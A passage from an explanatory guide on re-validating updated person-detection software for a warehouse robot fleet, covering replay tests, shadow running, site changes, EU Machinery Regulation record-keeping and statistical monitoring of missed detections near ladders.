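An update can invalidate much of this evidence. If the supplier changes the detector every three months, the fleet of 100 robots collects only 120,000 hours between versions. If no failure occurs in those hours, they show a failure rate below one in 40,000 hours. To carry evidence over from the old version, the supplier has to show what changed and what stayed the same.

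The supplier can start by replaying recorded approaches through the old and new versions of the detector. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 2,000 approaches and the new one fails on 12. The new version fails less often overall, but the update may have corrected 14 failures and introduced six others. Somebody should examine those six before any robot receives the update, particularly if one shows a person on a ladder.

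A replay can't show how the robot would have moved with the new software, because different movements would have changed the images its camera recorded. The next step is to run the new detector on working robots without letting it control them, and to compare its output with the old version's. The supplier can then let the new detector control a few robots, repeat part of the ladder test and keep the old version ready in case of trouble.

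Changes to the building need the same attention, because new lamps, racks, workwear or ladders can alter the images as much as a new detector alters their interpretation. A camera update that changes automatic exposure affects every image, though it may seem too minor to mention. The employer should list in advance which changes require a replay, which require the site test and which require barriers around the whole aisle until testing is complete.

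The EU Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale to be kept for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. An employer who makes a substantial change that the manufacturer had not planned can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. Retraining a detector on local images might count as such a change if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures.

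### Learning from failures near the ladder

The safety case should predict how often specific events will occur across the fleet, so that data from working robots can show if it is wrong. One useful count is how often the safety scanner stops a robot for something the detector had not reported. For each of these stops, the robot should save the images, raw detections, tracks, scanner data and commands from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after. The person using the ladder should also have a simple way to report a robot that came too close, because some misses will not appear in the robot's data.

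The site can decide beforehand how many such events it will accept. If the detector misses only one occupied ladder in 5,000, as claimed, the chance of at least one miss in the first 500 encounters is about 10%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. The site should therefore investigate after one miss and treat a second as strong evidence that the claim is wrong. It should then close aisles to robots during all ladder work until the supplier has found the cause and repeated the tests.
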